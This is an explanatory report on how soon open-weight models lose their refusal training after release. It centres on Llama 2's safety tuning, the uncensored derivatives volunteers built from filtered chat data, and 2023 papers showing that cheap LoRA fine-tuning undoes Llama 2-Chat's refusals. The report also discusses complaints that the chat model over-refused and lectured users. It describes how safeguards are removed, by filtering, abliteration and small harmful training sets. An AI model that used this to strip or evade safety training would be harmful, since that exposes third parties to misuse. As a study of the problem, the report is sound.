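# How quickly safety behavior is stripped from open-weight language models after release

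## Open-weight models, refusal training and how the lag is measured

An open-weight language model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Other people then publish altered copies that no longer refuse, often labeled "uncensored". Such copies have followed most major releases since Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023. The lag between a model's release and the first altered copy matters because, once a copy is public, anyone can use it to get answers that the original would refuse to give.

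A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them in current models) it uses to turn input text into output text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, place model releases on a scale of access. At the closed end, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, people can download the weights themselves. Such a release is usually not "open source", because most developers withhold the training data and code, and some, including Meta, attach licence conditions. That distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to remove a safeguard, because they need only the weights.

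The provider of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse and restrict access. Developers can ship filters with open weights, but users can trivially disable them, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out. The remaining safeguard is the behavior trained into the weights, which the developer cannot recall after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A host can still remove a model's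 page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual users but a weak one to determined users.

Altered copies are just as hard to recall. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modification can put a compromised model in front of many people. Because someone only has to do the work once, the date of the first success is the natural one to record, even though most users will never modify a model themselves.

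### From base model to instruct model

Developers make these models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Base models therefore do not refuse harmful requests, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) state in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

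The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an instruct model that answers what people ask. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common three-stage recipe. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses. Preference optimization then trains it on pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a checker rewards the correct ones. Developers vary the order and add stages, and they can train several models from one base. The models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026) include three trained from the same OLMo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that skips supervised fine-tuning.

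In this phase, models train on refusals alongside many other examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data mix for Olmo 3, with 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset in the safety category, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or roughly 0.5% and 1.5%. These shares give an idea of the scale, but they are a poor guide to how firmly a model learns a habit.

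Base models generally haven't learned to refuse, but there are exceptions. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, then adding them to the pretraining data. A base model trained on this data could have learned to refuse before post-training starts.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) covers explanatory refusals, which decline and name the policy behind the decision, and soft refusals, which offer advice or an alternative without saying no. Its refusal rate is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses. Its false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, that a model refuses because they look unsafe.

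Scoring rules also differ. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counts a partly helpful answer to an unsafe request as compliance and groups nonsense and software errors with refusals, so a model that often produces such failures appears more cautious than it is.

Official models also vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. In the tests for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests as released. An "uncensored" version that appears soon after the release of such a model is weak evidence of how quickly safety behavior can be removed, because the original had little of it.

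### Three routes to a refusal-free variant

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks an unmodified model into giving a harmful answer, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open models, but they take some skill to write, and a provider who spots one can block it. A change to the weights is permanent. Making it takes some skill, but people who download the altered model need none and can ask in plain words. Sokhansanj tested altered models with 50 prompts, 47 of which were direct requests.

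One of three ways to make a model of this kind is to train the base model on conversations that contain no refusals, without using the developer's own instruct model. This produces a separate instruct model that never learned to refuse, but it is easily mistaken for a modified version of the developer's. For example, the name of an early Llama 2 derivative, llama2_7b_chat_uncensored, suggests that someone uncensored Meta's chat model, but its Hugging Face page lists the 7-billion-parameter base model as the starting point, followed by about 19 hours of training on a single graphics processor.

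Alternatively, someone can retrain the instruct model on examples in which it complies until it learns to comply instead of refusing. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish training on harmful material, meant to make a model better at producing it, from training on data meant only to stop the model refusing. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on ordinary, harmless datasets has also weakened refusals by accident. Models that lose their safeguards unintentionally do not count as refusal-free variants, which must be meant to answer what the original refuses.

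The remaining route is to edit the instruct model's weights directly. The usual method, abliteration, suppresses the refusal direction, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. It involves no training, so Lin and colleagues describe it as the option that needs fewer resources.

Only retraining or editing the instruct model removes safety training. Training the base model bypasses it, so better refusal training would not slow this route. Developers could stop it by keeping the base weights private and publishing only the instruct model. The speed of this route therefore measures how quickly volunteers can build a chat model from raw weights, not how long safety training survives.

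Many pages labeled "uncensored" involve no new removal of safety behavior. Some hold compressed copies of existing variants, and others hold merges, which blend an altered model with others. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs, puts these in two separate categories. A compressed copy does help show that its parent existed by a certain date.

### Four measures of lag

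The lag is the time from publication of a model's weights to publication of a refusal-free variant. It may be two days or two months depending on what counts as a variant, so it is useful to distinguish four measures.

The loosest measure of lag is the time from a model's release to the first refusal-free variant of any kind. A retrained base model counts, and so does a variant of the smallest model in the family or an upload that nobody has tested. This figure is the easiest to find and the most likely to impress readers.

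The lag to a variant of the instruct model is the time from the release of the instruct weights to the publication of the first model made by retraining or editing them. It is the most direct measure of how long safety training lasts. Measuring it requires knowing which model the variant's maker started from and how they changed it, but makers often leave this out. 10a Labs, for example, found no sign of the technique in the metadata of 21% of the original variants it identified.

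Model families come in several sizes, and hobbyists favour those that run on a home computer. One of the lags therefore covers only the largest model in the family, from the day its weights appeared to the day a variant of it appeared. The largest model is normally the most capable, so its misuse would matter most. It is also the hardest to alter. Tse and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and running the biggest open-weight models takes enough computing power and expertise to confine the risk mostly to well-resourced actors. If they are right, this lag should be noticeably longer than the others.

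The strictest measure is the lag between a model's release and the appearance of a variant that somebody has tested and found both compliant and still capable. A variant that agrees to everything but answers badly doesn't count, because it has lost its usefulness along with its refusals. The lag ends on the day the variant appeared, even if the test came months later. Most variants have not been tested. Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories and tested 20 models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. These results are good evidence of compliance, but the sample is small and they don't measure lost ability.

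In a hypothetical example, the measured lag ranges from 2 to 21 days depending on which event ends the count. A developer releases base and instruct models in a small and a large size on 1 March. Someone uploads a version of the small base model trained without refusals on 3 March, an edited copy of the small instruct model on 8 March, and an edited copy of the large instruct model on 22 March. In May, a laboratory tests the edited large model and finds it compliant and undamaged. The lag is 2 days to the first upload, 7 days to the first edited instruct model, and 21 days to the first edited large model. It is also 21 days to the first model shown by testing to be compliant and undamaged, but that figure could not be known until May.

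The first measure can never exceed the other three, because every variant that meets a stricter test also meets the loosest one. The other three have no fixed order. For example, a well-equipped group might retrain the largest base model before anyone works on an instruct model.

### What repository dates can and cannot establish

Nearly all the dates come from Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, a page with its files and a history of changes, called commits. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* defines two dates for the repository as a whole, the date it was created and the date of its last commit. Each commit also has its own date. Measuring a lag requires the date on which the public could first download the weights, and none of these is that date.

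A Hugging Face repository can be created well before its model is available. According to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*, a repository starts out empty, and its owner can create it in private and make it public at any time. A variant's creation date is therefore the earliest date on which its page could have offered the model, and a lag measured to that date may be too short. A developer can also create an official repository days before an announcement, so the lag should be measured from when the weights became available, not from when the repository was created. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) dated models by their first commit in its study of trends on the site. This is somewhat better than using the creation date, but a first commit may contain only a description. The commit that added the weight files is better evidence, unless the owner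 has since squashed the history, which merges separate commits into one.

Missing pages cause the opposite error. If the true first variant has disappeared, the earliest surviving one is counted as the first, and the lag looks too long. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 95 of 52,227 repositories (0.2%) became unreachable during the study. That figure covers language models of every sort, and variants with refusals removed may well disappear more often. One account in a survey by 10a Labs had published 936 compressed copies, but its profile and models were gone from the site by the time the firm published. Outsiders can't tell whether a repository was deleted or made private, because a private one returns the same "not found" message to other visitors, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. Even a complete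 crawl, like the one for *Learning From the Best* (2026) that found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, captures only what is visible that day. If an original is gone, a dated copy by someone else still shows the latest date it could have appeared.

Renaming is less of a problem, because the site redirects the old address to the new one. But the security team Unit 42 found, according to SC Media, that a stranger can register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model under the old title, so an address in an old article may no longer lead to the same files.

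Researchers find variants mainly by searching for words such as "uncensored", but these labels are unreliable. The search by 10a Labs returned 17,727 repositories, of which a single AI classifier judged 30.3% to be false hits. Nobody checked the classifier's results against human judgment. Such searches may also miss variants with discreet names. The labels reflect what uploaders intended, and Sokhansanj cautions that models in the "uncensored" group may still refuse some prompts.

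Catalogue pages often give a publication date without a time, so a lag calculated from them can be wrong by almost a day in either direction. For example, Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and Featherless, a company that sells access to hosted models, lists 20 July as the publication date of *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*. The dates are two days apart, but the actual gap could be anywhere from just over 24 hours (late on the 18th to early on the 20th) to almost 72 (early on the 18th to late on the 20th). Likewise, consecutive dates can mean a gap of a few minutes or nearly 48 hours.

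Time zones shift these limits. Hugging Face's timestamps are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is seven hours ahead of California in July. If 18 July is a California date and 20 July is a UTC date, the range of 24 to 72 hours becomes 17 to 65. Other evidence can sometimes narrow the range. This model took about 19 hours to train, so unless its maker had the weights early, the finished files must have been uploaded at least 19 hours after the release, though the maker could have created an empty page sooner.

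An error of a day either way is negligible for a lag of several months, but not for a claim that the lag has fallen from two days to one. A lag of two calendar days can be anywhere from 24 to 72 hours, and a lag of one calendar day can be anything up to 48 hours, so the removal reported as faster may have been slower. Checking such a claim requires knowing the hour of release and the hour of upload.

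## Llama 2's safety tuning and its first uncensored derivatives, July 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). For each size, it published the weights of a base model and of Llama 2-Chat, an instruct model that Meta had spent months training to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Uncensored derivatives began to appear within a day or two. Volunteers made most of the early ones from the base weights, so they did not have to remove Llama 2-Chat's safety training.

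### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that Meta published with the models, reports that Meta did not filter toxic text out of the pretraining data, though it excluded some websites that held a lot of personal information. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as at least 50% likely to be toxic. Meta left the toxic text in because an unfiltered base model is useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and because heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. Meta also observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to learn safe behavior later. This choice left nearly all of the safety work to post-training, and the paper warns that people should deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning.

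Post-training began with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw out unsafe behavior, then wrote the response the model should give. Their instructions covered criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity (including self-harm), and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or money. They also covered ways of disguising a request, such as misspellings, false premises and role-play. A good response was supposed to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and then add further information if possible. After only a few thousand of these demonstrations, the model was writing safe responses that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta switched to reinforcement learning.

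At this stage, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behavior and, instead of writing the answers themselves, chose the safest of the model's responses. In 35% of the safety comparisons both responses were unsafe, so the annotators could only pick the less bad one. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt. Training pushes the score of the chosen response, r_c, above that of the rejected one, r_r, by minimizing −log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This quantity is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher and large when the rejected one does.

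Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two goals often conflict. An explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone cheat car buyers scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Adding a training term that helped the safety reward model separate safe responses from unsafe ones raised the share of unsafe responses it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

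Meta then used these scores to train the chat models. The 70B model generated several responses to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the highest-scoring one. Meta trained the smaller models on the 70B model's best responses instead of their own. It made five successive versions this way. For the last, it added a second algorithm, PPO, which keeps adjusting the model as it generates responses and receives scores.

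To find out how much the safety data mattered, Meta trained six experimental versions of Llama 2. Each used about 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus anywhere from none to all of roughly 100,000 safety samples. The version with no safety data wrote jokes for a comedy roast when asked. The version with a quarter of the safety data objected and then offered a few milder jokes, while the version with half refused. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed level.

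Meta also used context distillation. It put an instruction to be safe and responsible before a hostile prompt, collected the model's response, and then trained the model to give that response without the instruction. This could make its answers vague. When asked whether the Republican Party's elephant symbol meant that the party was fat and lazy, the model without distillation explained the nineteenth-century cartoon behind the symbol, while the distilled model's answer objected to political stereotyping and did not mention the cartoon. Meta therefore kept a distilled response only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

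More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. They included employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta used their findings in further training and tracked how many successful attack prompts each person could write per hour. For the 7B model, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new candidate model blocked 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. Meta held back a 34B model because it hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently.

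### Violations and false refusals

For the main safety test, Meta collected 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations designed to provoke unsafe answers. Three people rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response counted as a violation if the majority gave it one of the two lowest ratings. The paper shows the violation percentages only in charts. According to its text, Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than the other models at every size, followed by ChatGPT and Falcon, then MPT and Vicuna. Falcon, MPT and Vicuna were also open-weight models of the time. The text also gives scores of 3.88 for Falcon and 4.45 for the 34B version of Llama 2-Chat, but these appear to be average ratings, not violation percentages.

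Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the content standards behind this test probably favored their own model. An automatic test for toxic language shows more clearly how much post-training changed Llama 2. On that test, the 70B base model produced toxic text in 24.60% of cases and the 70B chat model in 0.01%. Meta published the weights of both models together.

Meta also measured false refusals of harmless requests. As Meta added safety data, false refusals on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from one (0.006%) to eight (0.05%), which implies a test set of about 16,000 prompts. The false-refusal rate ranged from 15% to 27% on a second set of 210 "borderline" prompts, which were harmless but contained words that often appear in unsafe requests. One such prompt asked for a recipe for the candy known as Christmas crack.

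*Llama We Doing This Again*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it absurd that a model could identify most unsafe requests with a false alarm rate of only 0.05%. A reader correctly replied that Meta had claimed only a low rate on the helpfulness prompts. That claim is quite believable, because few everyday requests look dangerous. But it is less relevant to novelists and security researchers, whose requests look more like the borderline set. Both figures come from the six experimental versions. The released models went through further training, including context distillation, so their rates may have differed.

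Meta conceded in the Llama 2 paper that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far", and that users might find the model refused too many requests or included too many safety details in its answers.

### Filtering refusals out of chat data, spring 2023

The method used to make the first uncensored Llama 2 models was older than Llama 2. Meta had released the first LLaMA in early 2023 only as a base model, so anyone who wanted a chat model had to make one. Developers usually collected many conversations with ChatGPT and trained LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT's responses. Vicuna and WizardLM, two popular chat models of that spring, were made this way.

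In his May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, explained how WizardLM learned to refuse requests as a side effect of its training, without anyone having to intend it. The training data, he wrote, came from ChatGPT and included answers in which it refused or evaded a question. A model trained on those answers learned when to refuse and even how to word the refusal.

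Hartford removed all the refusals and "biased" answers he could find from the WizardLM data, then repeated the original training on the rest, starting from the LLaMA base model. Others had already done the same for Vicuna, and he adapted their script. Training the 7B version took roughly 26 hours on four A100s, expensive data-center processors that anyone can rent by the hour. He published uncensored versions of WizardLM at 7B, 13B and 30B, and of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna, at 13B.

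Filtering of this kind can be crude and still work. George Sung, who later made one of the first uncensored Llama 2 models, used a filtered set of conversations that Hartford had published. By Sung's account, removing moral lecturing and stock disclaimers had cut the set from about 70,000 conversations to about 35,000. Losing half the examples did little harm because, as Sung explains, a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and the chat examples mainly teach it to follow instructions and answer in a certain style. Hartford similarly told a reporter for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI That Will Tell You How to Kill Yourself* that the information was already in the base model.

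### Hartford's reasons and the objections to them

Hartford thought it was good for popular web chatbots to refuse questions about making bombs or methamphetamine, and he recognized that refusals gave companies legal and political cover. But he objected that everyone else's models had inherited one company's choices.

Hartford's complaint was partly about culture. He thought ChatGPT reflected American popular culture and had a liberal bias, and that other countries, religions and political groups should be able to have their own models. One reader asked how he could tell that an answer was biased, and whether filtering would just replace one bias with another. This is a fair objection to removing "biased" answers, because that depends on the judgment of whoever does the filtering. It is a weaker objection to removing refusals, which the reader agreed were fairly easy to spot.

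Hartford also said that refusals interfered with legitimate uses, such as writing novels with murderous characters, erotic role-play and satisfying curiosity about dangerous subjects. His underlying argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, and told readers they were responsible for what they did with its output.

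This argument is stronger for risks to the owner than for risks to other people. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023), published in *The New York Times* on 2 July 2023, about two weeks before Llama 2 came out, reported on the dispute that models like Hartford's had set off. According to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of the article, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, objected that it would be easy to retrain an uncensored chatbot to push a particular story, and that it could then produce endless convincing variations of the same lie. The comparison with owning a knife leaves out this risk, because a knife's owner can't do anything similar with it.

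Hartford's remaining argument was more technical. He wrote that anyone who wants to give a model their own rules needs to start with one that follows instructions but has no rules built in. He told 404 Media that the organization running a service should decide the model's alignment, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own. This makes sense for organizations that add rules, but it doesn't cover someone who downloads the model and runs it at home, where there is no service provider to add them.

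In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford said his human critics were shrill, so he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the case against him. He allowed that both sides had some validity but insisted that his own argument was correct. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing behind Dolphin, his next series of models. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project and could decide only whether he should thank it when he released the model.

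### The first uncensored Llama 2 models

By July 2023, volunteers already had a known method, a set of filtered conversations and an audience. They needed only a better base model, which Llama 2 provided.

The earliest dated derivative is Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a 7B model from a company named Tap. Featherless' catalogue entry, *Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored* (2023), gives its publication date as 19 July, the day after Llama 2's release. Evidence on the model's Hugging Face site fits that date but does not quite prove it. Tap last updated a similarly named dataset there on 19 July and the model on 26 July. ZeKnow (2023), a member of Tap's team, praised the model on its discussion page on 21 July, in *This is an awesome model*. The lag was therefore one day if the catalogue is right, and probably no more than three. If Tap added the weights only with the last update, the lag was eight days.

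Tap had more hardware than most hobbyists. Its description of Luna, in TheBloke's *Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored*, mentions eight A100s and more than 40,000 long, model-generated conversations. (TheBloke was a volunteer who published compressed copies of hundreds of other people's models.) Tap describes Luna only as "Llama2 based", so it could have been built on either the base model or Llama 2-Chat.

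Sung's 7B model, llama2_7b_chat_uncensored, came next, with a catalogue date of 20 July. Sung trained it in 19 hours on a single A10G, a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Hartford had used far more hardware for a model of the same size two months earlier, but the comparison is a little unfair because Hartford went through the data three times and Sung only once.

Most of the saving came from the training method, QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ that has, for example, 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (about 16.8 million numbers) with W₀ + ΔW, where the correction ΔW is the same size. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and builds the correction by multiplying two small matrices, one tall and narrow and the other short and wide. In Sung's set-up, the two small matrices together held 1/256 as many numbers as W₀. Sung also applied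 LoRA to only some of the matrices, and by Sung's count trained 0.18% of the model's parameters. After training, the correction can be added to the original weights, which gives an ordinary model that runs at normal speed.

QLoRA saves further memory by storing the fixed weights at 4-bit precision during training. Sung saw memory use of about 14 GB with an earlier 7B model and noted that an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, also has 24 GB. Featherless' *arogov/llama2_13b_chat_uncensored* (2023) dates a 13B version to 24 July, six days after Llama 2's release. Its maker, who used the name arogov, trained it on the same filtered conversations in about 26.5 hours with two RTX 3090s.

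On 1 August, two weeks after the release, these models became much easier to use. *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (Ollama, 2023) announced that people could run Sung's uncensored 7B model through Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer. The announcement also offered a 13B model from Nous Research, trained on more than 300,000 instructions, and advertised its lack of "OpenAI censorship mechanisms". Like Hartford's diagnosis from the spring, that phrase refers to habits that come from ChatGPT's answers, even though Llama 2 had its own safety-trained chat model.

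The earliest dated 70B version is by Jarrad Hope. Featherless' *jarradh/llama2_70b_chat_uncensored* (2023) dates it to 3 August, a lag of 16 days for the largest model. Hugging Face records the last update to Hope's page on 10 August, so the lag can't have been much more than three weeks. In notes preserved in TheBloke's *Llama2 70B Chat Uncensored*, Hope credits Sung's model and Hartford's data. Training took about a week on one A100.

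Training took a week partly because Hope chose to go through the conversations three times. A single pass like Sung's would presumably have taken two or three days. Technical obstacles therefore contributed less to the wait for a 70B version than one might expect for a model ten times the size. Hope needed about 500 GB of memory, some of which could be disk space, to merge the LoRA correction into the original weights. That is far more than an ordinary home computer has, but it is easy enough to rent.

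On its *llama2-uncensored* download page for Sung's and Hope's models, Ollama recommends at least 8 GB of memory for the 7B version and 64 GB for the 70B. So in the summer of 2023, most people could realistically run only the smaller one at home.

None of these makers published a proper test of how often their model refused requests. Sung did report results on general benchmarks, which show that the model was still capable. It scored 44.49 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, while Meta reported 45.3 for the 7B base model. The gap means little because the two tests may have differed in their details. 404 Media later tried a few questions on Hartford's Dolphin version of Llama 2 7B, which objected to some harmful requests at first but complied when the reporter insisted. Those few answers from a different model don't establish how compliant Sung's was.

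### Whether over-refusal drove the demand

Hope blamed the uncensored versions on Llama 2-Chat's excessive caution. In notes that TheBloke reproduces, Hope calls Llama 2-Chat's answers "overbearing & patronising" and presents the uncensored 70B model as a critique of current approaches to AI safety. The notes use the question "What is a poop?" as an example. Llama 2-Chat first told the user that the word was not respectful and suggested alternatives, whereas Hope's model just defined it.

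Llama 2-Chat hadn't refused that question, so its response would not have counted as a false refusal in Meta's tests. Hope was annoyed by the lecture. Meta's 0.05% false-refusal rate could be accurate and still exclude much of what people disliked.

Others shared Hope's complaint. Within days of the release, Nathan Lambert covered the reaction in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, under the heading "too much RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lambert was fairly relaxed about it, and thought a company of Meta's size could be expected to err on the side of caution. Meta's example code had been adding default instructions to conversations, including one to avoid harmful or unethical content. A copy of Meta's notes on the code-hosting site OpenI shows that, after feedback from users, the company recommended dropping these instructions by default to reduce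 false refusals. Some of the excess caution therefore came from instructions that users could delete without changing the model's weights.

The dates cast doubt on this explanation. Luna and Sung's model both appeared within about two days of Llama 2, and Sung's had taken 19 hours to train, which left very little time for anyone to get frustrated with Llama 2-Chat and respond. Hartford's essay was already two months old, the argument over uncensored chatbots had reached *The New York Times*, and Hugging Face users had been complaining about "lobotomized" chat models made from the first LLaMA. Sung's stated motive for the earlier model made with the same method was to see what one person could do with fine-tuning.

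Demand for uncensored models therefore predated Llama 2-Chat, and the first two derivatives would very likely have appeared even if Meta had judged its refusals well. Over-refusal better explains what happened afterwards. Hope cited it as the reason for making the 70B version, and it may have helped attract users to Sung's and Hope's models, whose shared Ollama page eventually showed 2.6 million downloads. But the download count doesn't show whether people were tired of being lectured or wanted help with something harmful.

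### Bypassing Llama 2-Chat's safety training

Hope, like Sung, started from the base model. Hope's published training settings list a copy of the 70B base weights. Neither of their models therefore received the training that Meta gave Llama 2-Chat. The same seems to be true of arogov's 13B model, which Featherless describes as built on Llama 2 13B.

Before Llama 2, Sung seems to have used the same filtered conversations and type of processor to train OpenLLaMA-7B, a base model made as an independent copy of the first LLaMA. Sung's guide to that project lists LLaMA, Falcon and MPT as the powerful base models then available and does not mention Llama 2. A listing of Sung's code on Ecosyste.ms shows that the same program produced both uncensored models. Training took about 18 hours for OpenLLaMA and about 19 for Llama 2. Meta's safety work, with its annotators, reward models and 350 red-teamers,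 made essentially no difference to how much work Sung had to do, because it all went into a set of weights that Sung didn't use.

The two-day lag is therefore not evidence that Llama 2-Chat's safety training was weak. Withholding the base weights would have prevented this method, but it would also have denied researchers and companies the more flexible of the two models. Touvron and colleagues instead used the paper to advise users of the base models to take extra care with tuning, and Meta's license came with an acceptable use policy. Neither measure could physically prevent anyone from training on filtered conversations.

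The date of the first uncensored model made from Llama 2-Chat itself is unknown. Luna is the only candidate among these early models, since the others used the base model. If Tap built Luna from the chat weights, Tap overrode Meta's safety training within days of its release.

By starting from the base model, volunteers avoided Llama 2-Chat's refusals but also gave up the rest of Meta's chat tuning, including helpfulness training based on more than a million human comparisons. They replaced it with some 35,000 filtered conversations that originally came from ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted the quality of Meta's chat model without its refusals had to modify the chat weights directly, as academic researchers did that autumn.

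## Experiments on undoing Llama 2-Chat's safety training, autumn 2023

In October 2023, four papers reported that fine-tuning could easily undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training. Unlike most of the volunteers in July, these researchers started from the chat weights.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) modified eight chat models from five organizations, including two sizes of Llama 2-Chat. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared the smallest Llama 2-Chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's servers. The other two papers came from overlapping teams connected with Palisade Research. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) covered all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, while *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues,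 2023) concentrated on the 13B model.

| Paper | Llama 2-Chat sizes | Training examples | Cost or hardware | Main result, before and after | Ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 7B | 10, 50 or 100 | Five training steps for the 10-example run | Answers with the worst harm rating: 0.3% to 50% (10 examples) or 80% (50 or 100) | Tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| Yang and colleagues | 7B, 13B | 100 | One GPU-hour | Harmful questions answered: 0% to 98.5% (7B) and 99.5% (13B) | Average 47.2 to 47.3 (7B), 55.8 to 55.1 (13B) |
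| Lermen and colleagues | 7B, 13B, 70B | Withheld | One GPU, under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% (70B) | MMLU 62% to 63% (70B) |
| Gade and colleagues | 13B | Withheld | Under $200 | Refusals: 99% to 2% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |

### Results with 100 examples or fewer

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on a few harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They tested it on 330 different requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the main figure is the share of answers that scored 5, meaning they did everything the user had asked. Fine-tuning on 10 examples raised that share to 50%. Using 50 examples raised it to 80%, and 100 gave the same result.

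Ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to be obedient raised the rate of harmful responses from zero to as much as 72.1%. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, after removing anything related to safety. The content of the examples evidently mattered much more than their number, since about 50,000 from Alpaca raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1%, far less than ten harmful ones did.

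Fine-tuning weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behavior more than Llama 2-Chat's. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. After training on 100 harmful examples, its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46. Qi and colleagues did not measure general ability in any other model, but a badly damaged Llama 2-Chat would have struggled to give so many answers that scored 5 for harmfulness.

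Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat's averages on six standard tests barely changed after the modification. The largest drop was in the 13B model's math score, from 43.1 to 40.6. They tested safety with 200 questions from three categories left out of training, so the models could not simply repeat what they had learned. The training was entirely in English, yet the modified 13B model answered 98.5% of the same questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

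After training on 100 examples, the 7B model gave real answers to 98.5% of the harmful questions in Yang's test but scored only 80% in Qi's. Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring, since Yang's figure counts any real answer, regardless of severity. When two people graded the modified 13B model's answers for severity, they put 76% in the top category, close to Qi's figure.

Of the eight models Yang tested, Llama 2-Chat was the most cautious before fine-tuning. It answered none of the harmful questions, while the others answered between 8% and 25.5%. After fine-tuning, all eight answered at least 98%. Meta's extra safety work had made Llama 2-Chat safer as released but did not make it visibly more resistant to retraining.

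### The 13B and 70B models for under $200

Yang and colleagues lacked the hardware to fine-tune the 70B model. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned it on one GPU by combining LoRA with weights stored at 8-bit precision, which reduced the memory requirement to 70–80 GB. Their $200 budget covered renting the GPU and generating the training data.

The researchers wrote a test of 783 harmful requests in seven categories. The original 70B model refused 744 of them and the modified one refused 5. A person read all of the modified model's answers to catch refusals that an automatic search for stock phrases had missed. The team later added 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from the training data, and the modified model refused about a dozen of those. Its scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, each rose by one percentage point, too small a change to be meaningful.

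Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple jailbreak on the unmodified models, which still refused 35–55% of requests. Fine-tuning was therefore much more reliable than this jailbreak, though a more elaborate one might have narrowed the gap.

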